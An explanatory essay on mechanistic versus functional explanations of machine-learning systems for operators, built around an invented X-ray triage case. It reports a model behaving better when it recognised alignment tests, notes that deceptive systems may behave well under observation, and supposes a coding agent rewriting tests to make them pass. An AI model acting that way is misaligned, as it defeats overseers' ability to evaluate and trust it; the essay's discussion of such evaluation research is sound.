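# Which explanations help operators form accurate mental models of machine-learning systems

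## Operators, mental models and the kinds of explanation

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behavior comes largely from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical settings until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished program follows. A radiologist reads X-rays in the order a program suggests, a loan officer sees a risk score beside an application, and a software engineer lets a coding agent edit files. Each has to guess what the program will do, notice when it has gone wrong, and decide whether to accept its output.

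Researchers and developers offer explanations to help operators form accurate mental models of machine-learning systems. Some explanations describe the computation inside the system, some state what the system is for, some give a general rule that it follows, and others just report what it gets right and wrong. Whether any of these helps is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what counts as help. An operator can feel that they understand a system and still predict it badly, or predict it well and make no better decisions with it.

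### Who the operator is

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) treat a system as interpretable only to particular people, whom they classify by role. Creators build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions using what the operators pass on, and decision-subjects are affected by those decisions. The remaining roles are the people whose data was used in training and the examiners who audit the system. In the paper's loan example, the employee at the counter is the operator, the senior staff who set lending policy are the executors, and the applicant is the decision-subject. In the bail example, one judge is both operator and executor. They found the medical example harder to classify because the doctor and the patient both have some claim to be the one who decides.

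For questions about explanation, it makes sense to treat the operator and the executor as one role. An operator is then anyone who runs, supervises or relies on a system and decides when to use, check or override it. This excludes developers, who can inspect and change the system, and applicants or patients, who may want to contest a result but have no say in whether to follow the system. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) draws a related distinction by audience in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He reserves "explainability" for explanation aimed at end users and the people a decision affects, and "interpretability" in the narrow sense for explanation aimed at scientists. Operators belong to the first audience, though much of what researchers now propose to show them comes from work intended for scientists.

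AI companies use the word differently. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and it uses "operators" for those who build products on Anthropic's programming interface. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the equivalent group "developers". The European Union's AI Act defines "operator" more broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the term covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A hospital trust could therefore be an operator in the legal sense even if nobody on its board ever saw an output. For mental models, the relevant operator is the person who works with the outputs, such as the radiologist on the night shift.

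### What makes a mental model accurate

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to predict and explain what the system does. According to Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, people build it through interaction, and what they already know and expect shapes it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who believes that a computer displays whatever they type and remembers it once they press "save". This model includes nothing about memory or disks, but it lets the person predict that switching the machine off before saving will lose the work, which a novice needs to know more than any fact about disks.

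Researchers judge the accuracy of a mental model by two standards. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, call for the mental model to match how the system actually works, because people base their predictions, and ultimately their decisions, on it. Other researchers judge it by results: *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) cites work by Bansal and colleagues that used people's task performance as the indicator of accuracy. The novice's mental model does well when judged by task performance but poorly when judged by how closely it matches the system.

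Neither performance nor congruence is a sufficient standard alone. People can perform well for reasons unrelated to their mental model, for instance because the system is nearly always right. Full congruence is impossible, since nobody can memorize a network with billions of settings, and no partial level is clearly enough. The workable standard is accuracy for a task, which means that a person can correctly make the predictions the task requires, including predictions about where the system fails. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) likewise counts knowledge of a system's limits and boundary conditions as part of a good mental model.

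A user's mental model can be accurate for one task and dangerously wrong for another. Sanchez and colleagues imagine a user who falsely believes that a coding agent cannot read the files that a project's .gitignore excludes from version control. This user may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company, but might still predict the agent's edits to the code perfectly well.

### Four kinds of explanation

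Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's chapter *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* gives two explanations for why an alarm clock beeps. One is that a circuit between a power source and a buzzer has closed. This is a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for behavior in terms of parts, their states and the causal steps between them. The other is that the clock is there to wake its owner. This is a functional explanation, which accounts for behavior in terms of what the thing, or a part of it, is for.

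Two more answers are possible. One is that clocks of this make beep whenever the displayed time reaches the set time. This is a principle-level explanation, a general rule from which one can derive behavior in many cases. The other could come from someone who has only kept a log, and who reports that the clock beeped at seven on thirty mornings and stayed quiet on the two mornings after a power cut. This is a behavior description, which covers what the system does with which inputs, including its errors, but gives no reason. The difference between a rule and a log is small but important, because anyone who states the rule is also making a claim about mornings that nobody has observed yet.

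The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a well-known early version of the contrast between mechanism and function. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes several "stances" from which a person can predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from the object's actual physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one predicts from the functions of the thing and its parts, assuming that every part does its job. In a later passage that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote, Dennett imagines recognizing an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock. He can press a few buttons and expect a loud noise some hours later without working out any physics. The design stance takes little effort because one can predict "irrespective of the physical constitution or condition of the innards" (Dennett, 1971). But he argued that one can predict a malfunction only from the physical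 stance, as when one notices that nobody has plugged the machine in.

Dennett added an intentional stance for machines too complicated for the other two. Someone playing against a good chess computer can best predict its next move by asking which move would be most rational, given the goal of winning and the position on the board. Because this stance predicts from goals, it belongs with functional explanation. It assumes that the design is optimal as well as in working order, and a prediction can fail if either assumption is false.

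The physical and design stances do not correspond exactly to mechanistic and functional explanation. *Making the "stance" explicit*, a forum post, roughly equates them for neural networks. In it, the physical account of an output cites the neurons that fired, and the design account cites what the makers built the network to do. But Dennett's own first example of the design stance is a person who knows the chess program and predicts its reply by following the instructions. Most people today would call that mechanistic, since it runs through states and steps, even though it leaves out the electronics. A mechanistic explanation of a network's computation also leaves out the hardware, so an operator could trace every step of the computation and still not foresee a memory chip failing. The engineer Jens Rasmussen avoided choosing between two kinds of explanation by arranging descriptions of a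 machine in levels that run from physical form up to purpose.

### How deep the difference goes

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld distinguish two claims about mechanistic and functional understanding. One, the weak differentiation thesis, is that the two have importantly different objects, because someone who understands the mechanism and someone who understands the function understand different dependence relations. They illustrate functional understanding with a passage from William James. Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, and if something blocks the way, they press against it. Romeo moves toward Juliet, and if there is a wall, he climbs it. Romeo's goal stays fixed while his path varies, so anyone who knows the goal can predict where he will end up without knowing how he will get there.

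The strong differentiation thesis is that functional and mechanistic understanding differ in how they relate mind to world, as well as in their objects. A difference in objects is not enough to establish this. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out that statistics supports inductive inferences and geometry supports deductive ones, yet people do not usually conclude that there are two kinds of knowing. They offer two tentative arguments for the strong thesis. The first is that someone who knows what a clock is for can ask whether it did its job well, whereas a causal process alone provides no standard for judging it. The second is that functional understanding depends less on the facts. A person can be satisfied that the clock beeped because it was designed to, without knowing whether its works are electronic or pneumatic, but a mechanistic explanation must describe how the beep was actually produced.

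The argument from standards does not clearly establish its conclusion. The purpose of the clock may be just one more thing that a person knows, in which case the weak thesis covers it. But the two observations are useful to an operator whether or not the strong thesis is true. An operator needs to know what a system is for to call an output an error. And a person who knows only what it is for doesn't know most of what happens inside it, which will matter whenever the system reaches the usual result by an unusual route.

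### A stricter definition for neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the insides of neural networks, want a narrower kind of explanation than "parts and causal steps". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the neural network and not the software around it. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it refers to really exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. It must also be falsifiable, which their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains as yielding testable predictions.

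They contrast the causal-mechanistic condition with three alternatives. A telic explanation appeals to purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. A nomological explanation appeals to general laws or principles. A statistical explanation requires only that X change the probability of Y (P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y)), so warm weather "explains" ice cream sales. Telic and nomological explanations correspond closely to functional and principle-level explanations, respectively. A statistical explanation is about as much as one can extract from a behavior description.

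Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish matching a network's outputs from matching its steps. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer, s_i, closely match the network's values, x_i, on the relevant inputs. Two procedures can produce the same outputs but differ at every layer, in which case at most one of them can be the procedure the network carries out.

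Two of the conditions fit poorly with what operators need. One requires explanations to be about the model, but operators work with whole systems. A language model by itself yields only probabilities for the next piece of text, while the product adds a way of choosing among them and often tools or further models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that model-level explanations may be insufficient when the relation between model and system is complex. The ontic condition excludes rules of thumb that predict well but refer to nothing real in the network, though an operator might find such a rule very useful. An explanation can therefore fail as mechanistic interpretability and still help an operator, so preferring one kind of explanation to another requires a separate argument.

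### Four senses of "functional"

The word "functional" causes confusion in this literature because it has more than one meaning. In one sense, it concerns inputs and outputs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) traces this use to Hilary Putnam's functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever its physical material. AI designers took from functionalism the idea of "functional equivalence" between a program and a human faculty, as opposed to a "structural" likeness between their inner workings. When writers loosen this idea further to cover only input-output behavior, an account of function is just a behavior description.

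In a second sense, a thing's function is its purpose, such as a clock's purpose of waking somebody. In a third sense, it is the role of a part within a mechanism. Dennett's example is a radio engineer's wiring diagram, in which each resistor and transistor has its task. Mechanistic explanations often include statements about roles, because it is hard to describe a circuit without mentioning what its parts contribute. "Functional explanation" covers purpose and role, but not bare input-output behavior.

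Kulesza and colleagues distinguish "functional" from "structural" mental models. Someone with a functional model knows how to use a thing but not how it works in detail, while someone with a structural model knows how and why it works. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) review 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They describe functional models as being about how the system behaves and structural models as being about how it works internally. They found that this distinction is too narrow for what researchers now study, since people also picture AI systems by analogy or as if they were human.

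Someone can develop a functional mental model of a system by using it for long enough, even without a functional explanation. Conversely, a new employee who knows exactly what a system is for may not know how to use it.

### An invented example: the mark in the corner

In this invented case, a hospital uses a neural network to sort chest X-rays. The network scores each film, and a program puts those scoring above 0.70 at the top of the radiologist's queue. Patients too ill to walk to the X-ray department are X-rayed at the bedside with a portable scanner that prints PORTABLE in a corner of the image. In the training data, films with this mark came more often from patients in danger, so the network learned to respond to the letters as well as the lungs. The radiologist on duty is the operator, and she can receive any of four explanations.

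| Kind of explanation | Text for the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Behavior description | On 2,000 past films, the program put 92% of urgent films with the mark at the top, and 61% of urgent films without it. It also put 30% of the non-urgent films with the mark there. |
| Mechanistic | One group of units responds to cloudy patches in the lungs and another to the corner letters. A later layer adds the two signals. The letters add 0.25 to the score, and films above 0.70 go to the top. |
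| Functional | The program is there to bring patients who need treatment now to the radiologist first. The units that respond to the letters serve as a gauge of how ill the patient was before the scan. |
| Principle-level | Of two films with identical lungs, the one with the mark always scores higher. |

The behavior description already improves her work, because she can expect about four in ten urgent films without the mark to be further down the queue, and she can look for them. But she cannot tell from it whether the mark causes the difference. Bedside patients are sicker, so their lungs may look worse, and a program that ignored the mark could produce the same percentages. She therefore cannot predict what will happen if the hospital buys a scanner that prints no mark.

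With the mechanistic explanation she has one. Take a film whose lungs contribute 0.55. With the mark it scores 0.80 and goes to the top, and without it the film scores 0.55 and waits. Once the new scanner arrives, every bedside film whose lungs contribute more than 0.45 and no more than 0.70 will drop out of the top group. What she lacks is any idea of how many such films come in during a night. She also finds nothing in the explanation to mark the letters as a fault, since cloudy patches and printed letters appear in it side by side as causes. (A purist would add that the 0.70 cutoff lies outside the network and so outside a model-level explanation. She needs it all the same.)

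The functional explanation gives her the missing standard for judging mistakes. If the program exists to bring urgent patients forward, a routine check-up at the top of the queue is a mistake. But given only the sentence about the program's purpose, she would predict that it ranks films by how ill the patients are, and she would be wrong about exactly those films where the letters change the ranking. The sentence about the units' role lets her predict more. If the letters stand in for illness, the ranking will be wrong when a technician takes the portable scanner round a ward for routine films. She still could not say by how much, and the phrase "gauge of how ill the patient was" may make a shortcut sound sensible.

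From the principle she can derive the order of any two films with identical lungs, including films unlike any in the 2,000. She can also infer that covering the mark will never raise a score. She cannot infer whether covering it would move a film out of the top group, and the principle does not apply to films with different lungs. If the developer had instead published "rank films by medical urgency alone" as a statement of intent, she would be wrong to read it as a description of this program. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge the same gap between intent and behavior when they warn that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the ideals in the constitution.

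Every statement in the table is true of the invented program, so all four explanations are sound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense. They fall short in completeness, which is the share of the system they cover.

### Measuring whether an explanation worked

To decide which text to give its radiologists, the hospital could show them new films and ask where the program will place each one. This tests forward simulation, which means predicting the system's output for a given input. The hospital could also show them a film with its score and ask what would happen to the score if somebody covered the mark. This tests counterfactual simulation, which means predicting how the output changes when the input changes.

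In a case like this one, a radiologist could do well on forward simulation without knowing that the mark exists. The program is mostly right, so she can make her own diagnosis and assume that the program agrees, just as Dennett's chess player predicts the computer by looking for the best move. The test is informative about her mental model only if it includes films on which the program and a competent reader disagree. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass this way, because covering the letters changes the program's score but not her diagnosis.

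Error detection is the ability to recognize that a given output is wrong. According to the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper, the joint performance of people and AI depends on this ability as well as on the AI's accuracy. Here too, expertise can substitute for a mental model. A radiologist who reads every film from scratch will catch many errors without knowing anything about the program, but the program won't save her any time.

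Decision accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions, made with the system's help, that are correct. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Two people can have the same decision accuracy but rely on the system differently. Suppose a program sorts 100 films into "urgent" and "not urgent" and gets 90 right. One radiologist always follows it, so she makes 90 correct decisions and overrides none of the 10 errors. A colleague overrides 8 of the 10 errors but also 8 of the 90 correct outputs, so he too makes 82 + 8 = 90 correct decisions. The hospital would want to train them differently, but it can see this only by counting separately how often each follows correct outputs and how often each overrides wrong ones.

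The easiest measure is self-rated understanding, in which radiologists rate how well they understand the program on a scale from one to seven. Sanchez and colleagues list comprehension scales and prediction tests among the many ways researchers elicit mental models, and warn that results are hard to compare because the methods rest on different assumptions. Self-ratings can also be high when understanding is poor. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of devices such as helicopters and flush toilets, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. Kulesza and colleagues describe a study by Cramer and colleagues in which explanations helped people believe they understood a recommender, but the experimenters did not measure their actual mental models, so the study could not show whether their understanding had improved too.

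The size of the illusion may also vary with the kind of explanation. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report a suggestion that people mistake knowing what a device is for with knowing how it works. Consistent with this, Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla found in 2010 that people who were thinking more abstractly, which goes with thinking in terms of functions, overestimated their mechanistic understanding by more. If the hospital chose its text by self-ratings, it might choose the functional explanation for that reason alone, even if the radiologists who read it had no idea how the new scanner would affect their queue.

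## The arguments for mechanistic and for functional explanation

Much of the case for preferring one kind of explanation rests on argument rather than tests with operators. Advocates of mechanistic explanation point to situations the operator has never seen, while advocates of functional explanation point to how little an operator can keep in mind.

### The argument from unusual conditions

The mechanistic argument has three premises:

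1. Operators most need to predict what a system will do in unusual conditions.
2. The record of the system's past behavior covers mostly usual conditions.
3. The mechanism fixes the system's behavior in usual and unusual conditions alike.
4. Therefore, operators need to know the mechanism.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook criticize a "divide-and-conquer" strategy in which researchers build a separate explanation tool for each context. One example is LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single output to show which input features mattered most. They grant that LIME has helped people judge rival classifiers, but argue that nobody can work out from many such local results how the whole system functions or how it will behave in a new context.

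Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They argue that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network's insides found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the effect easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness might exist where the stakes are higher, such as in an airport weapons scanner.

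In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), makes a similar argument about language models. Developers set the conditions under which a model grows, but its internal workings emerge from training. Amodei argues that people who don't understand those workings cannot meaningfully predict harmful behavior that nobody intended, and so struggle to rule it out. He makes the same complaint about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, because people can currently find them only by trying them.

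The premise that unusual conditions matter most holds in some jobs but not in all. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 ordinary X-rays a year and gets 5% of them wrong, and also sorts 50 films of an unfamiliar kind and gets 40% of those wrong. It makes 500 ordinary errors and 20 unusual ones. If explanations of the two kinds of error would help a radiologist catch the same share of each, the explanation of ordinary errors is more useful unless an unusual error does more than 25 times as much harm. An unusual error might well be that harmful at the airport, where a single missed gun can do more harm than years of needless bag searches.

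The premise about the record is true of records that operators collect passively, but testers can create unusual conditions on purpose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend behavioral studies that systematically map edge cases and patterns of breakdown. Kästner and Crook argue that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to test exhaustively. They are right, but one apple and one label would have been enough to expose CLIP's flaw, and the hard part was thinking of that test.

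Amodei has a better reason to distrust the record, which is that a deceptive system may behave well whenever people are watching. He compares judging such a system by its conversation to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a similar case. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

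More tests of the same kind would not have corrected the 0%. But Nanda and colleagues stress that the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of the model's internals and derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The case is good evidence for looking inside a model, but it isn't evidence that anyone needs to understand the whole mechanism.

The remaining premise, that the mechanism determines behavior, is close to true by definition if "mechanism" means everything that affects the output. For a language model in use, the mechanism then includes random choices between words, the tools the model can call and its users' replies. Kästner and Crook concede that knowing the network will not be enough to predict exactly what happens in a social setting.

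The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. It also requires that operators can derive predictions from the account of the mechanism they receive, and that nobody else can do this for them. The second assumption is doubtful given what the argument's supporters write. Kästner and Crook write of "domain experts" who predict and control the system, and observe that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. Williams and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as research that chiefly serves researchers and developers, not end users. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", and in medicine doctors read the scans. So the argument may establish that somebody should study the mechanism, but that somebody need not be the airport guard, who can work from a one-line warning about written labels.

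### Whether a short account of a mechanism still predicts

A more serious objection is to the assumption that operators can derive predictions from the explanation they receive. A complete account of the mechanism could be used to predict everything the system does, but a summary simple enough for a person to keep in mind may be of little use for prediction.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary on the website AI Frontiers, make this point in terms of size. The file that holds an advanced model's settings takes up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a reduction by a factor of at least a billion. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, they argue, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They add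 that compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. This is a problem for the mechanistic argument, because unusual cases were the reason for wanting to know the mechanism.

They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). After months of work, the researchers identified a group of components involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been contributing. An operator who had learned only about those components would have had no reason to expect this.

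Kästner and Crook reply that an explanation need not go down to single parameters, since patterns recur throughout a network and relatively abstract descriptions will often be enough. They cite Chris Olah and colleagues, who found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves. It has about 50,000 parameters spread over five early layers, but Olah's group can explain it in a couple of sentences: simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into curves. The group tested the circuit on artificial curves with different colors and fills to make sure it didn't detect only certain curved objects. One of them then followed the explanation to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

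Here the researchers did compress a mechanism, and the reconstruction was a demanding check. But an operator learns from the summary only that part of the network detects curves, not which photographs the classifier will get wrong.

Others expect more from compression. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, compares mechanistic understanding to a software debugger. A programmer who prints out a few values at a time can believe a false theory for hours, whereas a debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also reports rapid progress in shortening explanations. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words). Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. His team has since explained behaviors of similar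 complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite even, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the approach as "a very ambitious bet" that is still far from explaining the complex behavior of the most powerful models.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about existing networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field misread its early evidence to the contrary. If he is right, researchers can study networks directly without first untangling them. But a network made entirely of understandable parts can still have far too many for an operator to remember. A commenter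 on Gao's post argues that even to answer one question about a model with complete confidence, a person must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it invalidates the answer.

That standard is higher than operators need. An explanation must approach the size of the model only if it has to reproduce all of the model's behavior. A short causal statement such as "The printed mark adds 0.25 to the score" lets operators predict what will happen with a scanner that the hospital hasn't bought yet. The comparison of file sizes also counts equally against mechanistic and functional explanations, because a kilobyte of text would have to leave out edge cases whether it described circuits or purposes.

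### The argument from short descriptions

The functional argument therefore needs more than the limits of memory. It runs as follows:

1. People can hold only short descriptions of a complex system.
2. The short descriptions that predict well are descriptions of function.
3. Operators' decisions depend on what the system will do.
4. Therefore, operators need functional explanations.

The argument for functional explanation depends almost entirely on the claim that the best short descriptions are about function. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings to support a similar claim. If a wall blocked Romeo's way, an account of his muscles would become outdated, but "he is trying to reach Juliet" would still be true. Similarly, retraining a model changes millions or billions of numbers. A description of the old circuits may no longer apply, but "it sorts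 X-rays by urgency" can remain true after any number of updates.

People also seem to find such predictions easy. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe studies by Woodward and colleagues in which infants who saw a reach as directed at a goal expected the next reach to have the same goal, even if it took a different route.

But Romeo gets past the wall because he notices it and can climb. A classifier with fixed settings is often more like the filings. When the hospital's new scanner stops printing the mark, the program gives lower scores to patients who arrived in a bad state, instead of switching to another way of identifying them. Its stated purpose is as stable as Romeo's, but like the filings, it achieves that purpose only if nothing gets in the way. An operator has to know whether a system is more like Romeo or the filings before relying on a functional explanation of it.

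A coding agent that tries one approach after another until its tests pass is much more like Romeo, and its goal is a good predictor of where it will end up. But the operator may care how it gets there. Someone who knows only that the agent is trying to make the tests pass cannot tell whether it will repair the program or rewrite the tests.

The premise that decisions depend on what the system will do holds for the many decisions where only the final output matters. For others, the operator also has to explain how the system reached that output. Amodei notes that the law requires explanations for decisions such as mortgage assessments, so a lender would have to give the applicant a reason even if it could predict every score perfectly.

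Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from complexity seems at first to support the functional side. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and that psychologists rarely explain behavior by adding up the contribution of every neuron. They want researchers to start with higher-level properties and work down. As evidence that single components matter less than their organization, they cite the finding that models often keep much of their behavior after researchers remove entire layers.

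A high-level description need not state a function, though. Meteorologists describe storms using general principles, even though storms have no purpose. Representation engineering, the method Hendrycks and Hiscott favor, also looks inside the model, since it studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic research must be reductionist, arguing that mechanisms exist at many levels and that no level is the only real one. Even Amodei accepts that people understand economies and snowflakes through principles rather than in detail. The argument from complexity supports short, high-level descriptions, and a statement of purpose is only one kind.

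### The case for studying behavior first

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise another objection to the mechanistic approach in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They doubt that researchers can establish what a language model believes, wants or intends by examining its internal states. Chalmers had called for explaining AI systems in terms of such attitudes, arguing that they are central to how people explain one another.

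Much of the research on belief uses a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity and labels such as "true" and "false". If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, researchers infer that the network represents truth. This inference can be wrong. One probe trained on affirmative sentences did not work on negated ones, so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later probes did better.

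Their deeper worry is that a successful probe is consistent with more than one attitude toward a claim. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes. Both affect what an agent does, so a probe might find the same signal in either case. To tell them apart, someone has to raise the stakes and see whether the model still relies on the claim. This could matter to an operator who has seen a model rely on an assumption in low-stakes tasks and is about to give it a high-stakes one.

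Friedman and Duede borrow two animal examples from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would conclude that flight exists. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet to avoid jamming each other's ability to locate objects. Scientists mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realized only after watching fish hunt that such wide signals were mainly communication and that prey produced narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

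The fish example is a good argument for studying behavior before examining a system's internals, but a weaker one for leaving mechanisms out, because the scientists found a mechanism. Williams and colleagues conclude more modestly that each kind of evidence depends on the other. Friedman and Duede don't dismiss internal methods either, but they deny that these methods provide the whole explanation or even the largest part of it.

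Friedman and Duede propose observing language models while varying four things: the model's settings and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use. This is directly useful to operators, because a record of how an assistant behaved without access to email is a poor guide to what it will do once somebody connects it to an inbox. But Friedman and Duede largely set aside whether models have mental states, so an account they would approve of need not mention purposes. They agree with the functional argument only in what they oppose, and a description of behavior that covers enough contexts would suit them at least as well as a functional explanation.

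### Where predictions from purpose fail

Functional explanations predict a system's behavior worst when it malfunctions, as Dennett's example of the unplugged machine showed. "It brings urgent patients to the front" describes what the program does when it works correctly. Knowing this purpose, the radiologist can recognize a misplaced film as an error once she sees it, but she can't predict from the purpose alone which film the program will misplace.

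A second difficulty is that a network can acquire a different function from the one its developers intended. CLIP is a better example of this than Kästner and Crook's discussion suggests. Its developers trained it to match images with the text around them on the internet, and reading the words in a picture helps with that task. The "phone" answer looks like a malfunction only to someone who thought CLIP was built to name objects. An operator who had been told that would have confidently expected CLIP to recognize the apple, and would have been wrong. A defender of functional explanation can reply that explanations should state the function the network actually acquired. But someone has to discover that function first, by testing the network's behavior or looking inside it, and the quality of the explanation depends on how well they do so.

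Functional explanations can also lead people to see purposes that aren't there. Operators often have to answer quickly, and Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld review evidence that adults under time pressure accept functional explanations that science does not support, such as "water condenses to moisten the air".

With language models, even specialists disagree about which attributions are false. Friedman and Duede discuss an experiment on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. The model seemed to settle on a final word in advance, yet an unused alternative rhyme still influenced the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence against a human-like intention, because people who commit to a plan normally stop weighing the alternatives. Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a backup plan and shape their main plan around it. An operator who hears that a model "intends" to finish a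 task in a certain way will probably expect it to persist, but the experiment doesn't settle whether it would.

### How the type of explanation changes what people infer

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the kind of explanation a person receives affects what they predict. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) tested a version of this assumption in *Explanation and inference*, using invented plants, animals and manufactured objects.

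In their first experiment, 252 people recruited online each read about one item, such as the narp, a speckled plant. The XP2 gene causes the narp's speckles, which attract butterflies that help with pollination. Participants explained in a sentence why narps have speckles, and could mention the gene, the butterflies, both or neither. They then read about two more speckled plants: tomas, which have the XP2 gene but whose speckles serve as camouflage, and laks, which have a different gene but whose speckles also attract butterflies. Participants answered three questions about each plant on a scale from 1 to 9, such as how likely its speckles were to be high in contrast if those on narps were.

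People who had given a functional explanation rated properties as about 0.9 points more likely to carry over to the item with the shared function. Those who had given a mechanistic explanation rated the item with the shared mechanism only about 0.3 points higher than other participants did, which was not a statistically significant difference. More than twice as many people gave a functional explanation (193) as a mechanistic one (91).

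These results could simply reflect that people who already think in terms of functions both explain and generalize that way. Lombrozo and Gwynne therefore supplied the explanation in their second experiment, with 484 people. Everyone read about both the cause and the function, followed by a sentence telling them that they now knew why narps have speckles, citing either the gene or the butterflies. Items with the shared function received an average rating of 6.07 after the functional sentence and 5.69 after the mechanistic one. Items with the shared mechanism averaged 5.57 and 5.67, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants later explained new items in their own words, they tended to use the kind of explanation they had been given, even if they had moved from living things to manufactured objects.

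One sentence that added no facts changed what people inferred about new cases. The shift was small (0.38 points on a nine-point scale) and reliable only for functional explanations. Lombrozo and Gwynne suggest that participants may have understood butterflies better than fictional genes, or that the mechanistic sentence repeated what everyone already took to be the cause. The experiments measured which way people generalized. They could not measure accuracy because the questions had no right answers, so the results don't show that functional explanations are better.

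Thinking of a program by its function could help or harm operators. Suppose a radiologist moves to a hospital whose program has the same purpose as her old one but a different design. If she thinks of the old program by its function, she may be more inclined to expect the new one to behave the same way. Whether she is right depends on whether the behavior came from the programs' shared purpose or from the old program's mechanism.

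### Models that answer to both behavior and causes

Budding and Zednik (2024) argue in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* that researchers need not choose between the two approaches. Top-down methods, such as LIME or training a simple decision tree to imitate a network's outputs, begin with behavior. They can describe and predict what a system does, but they don't guarantee that it works the way the imitation suggests. A tree may classify a picture as a cat because of its pointy ears when the network used something else. Bottom-up methods begin with parts of the network, for example by generating the image that most strongly activates a given neuron. They can show engineers where to intervene, but they rarely predict what the whole system will do.

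Budding and Zednik think that people need both abilities before they can trust a system. A bank has to predict that its credit program will treat women and men equally. A carmaker whose vision module misses cyclists has to know what to change. Their solution is to build what cognitive scientists call a cognitive model, an abstract mathematical or computational account of the process that produces the behavior. The account has to reproduce what the system does, and it also has to match causes inside it. (A cognitive model in this sense is a scientist's construction, as they point out, and not a mental model in somebody's head.)

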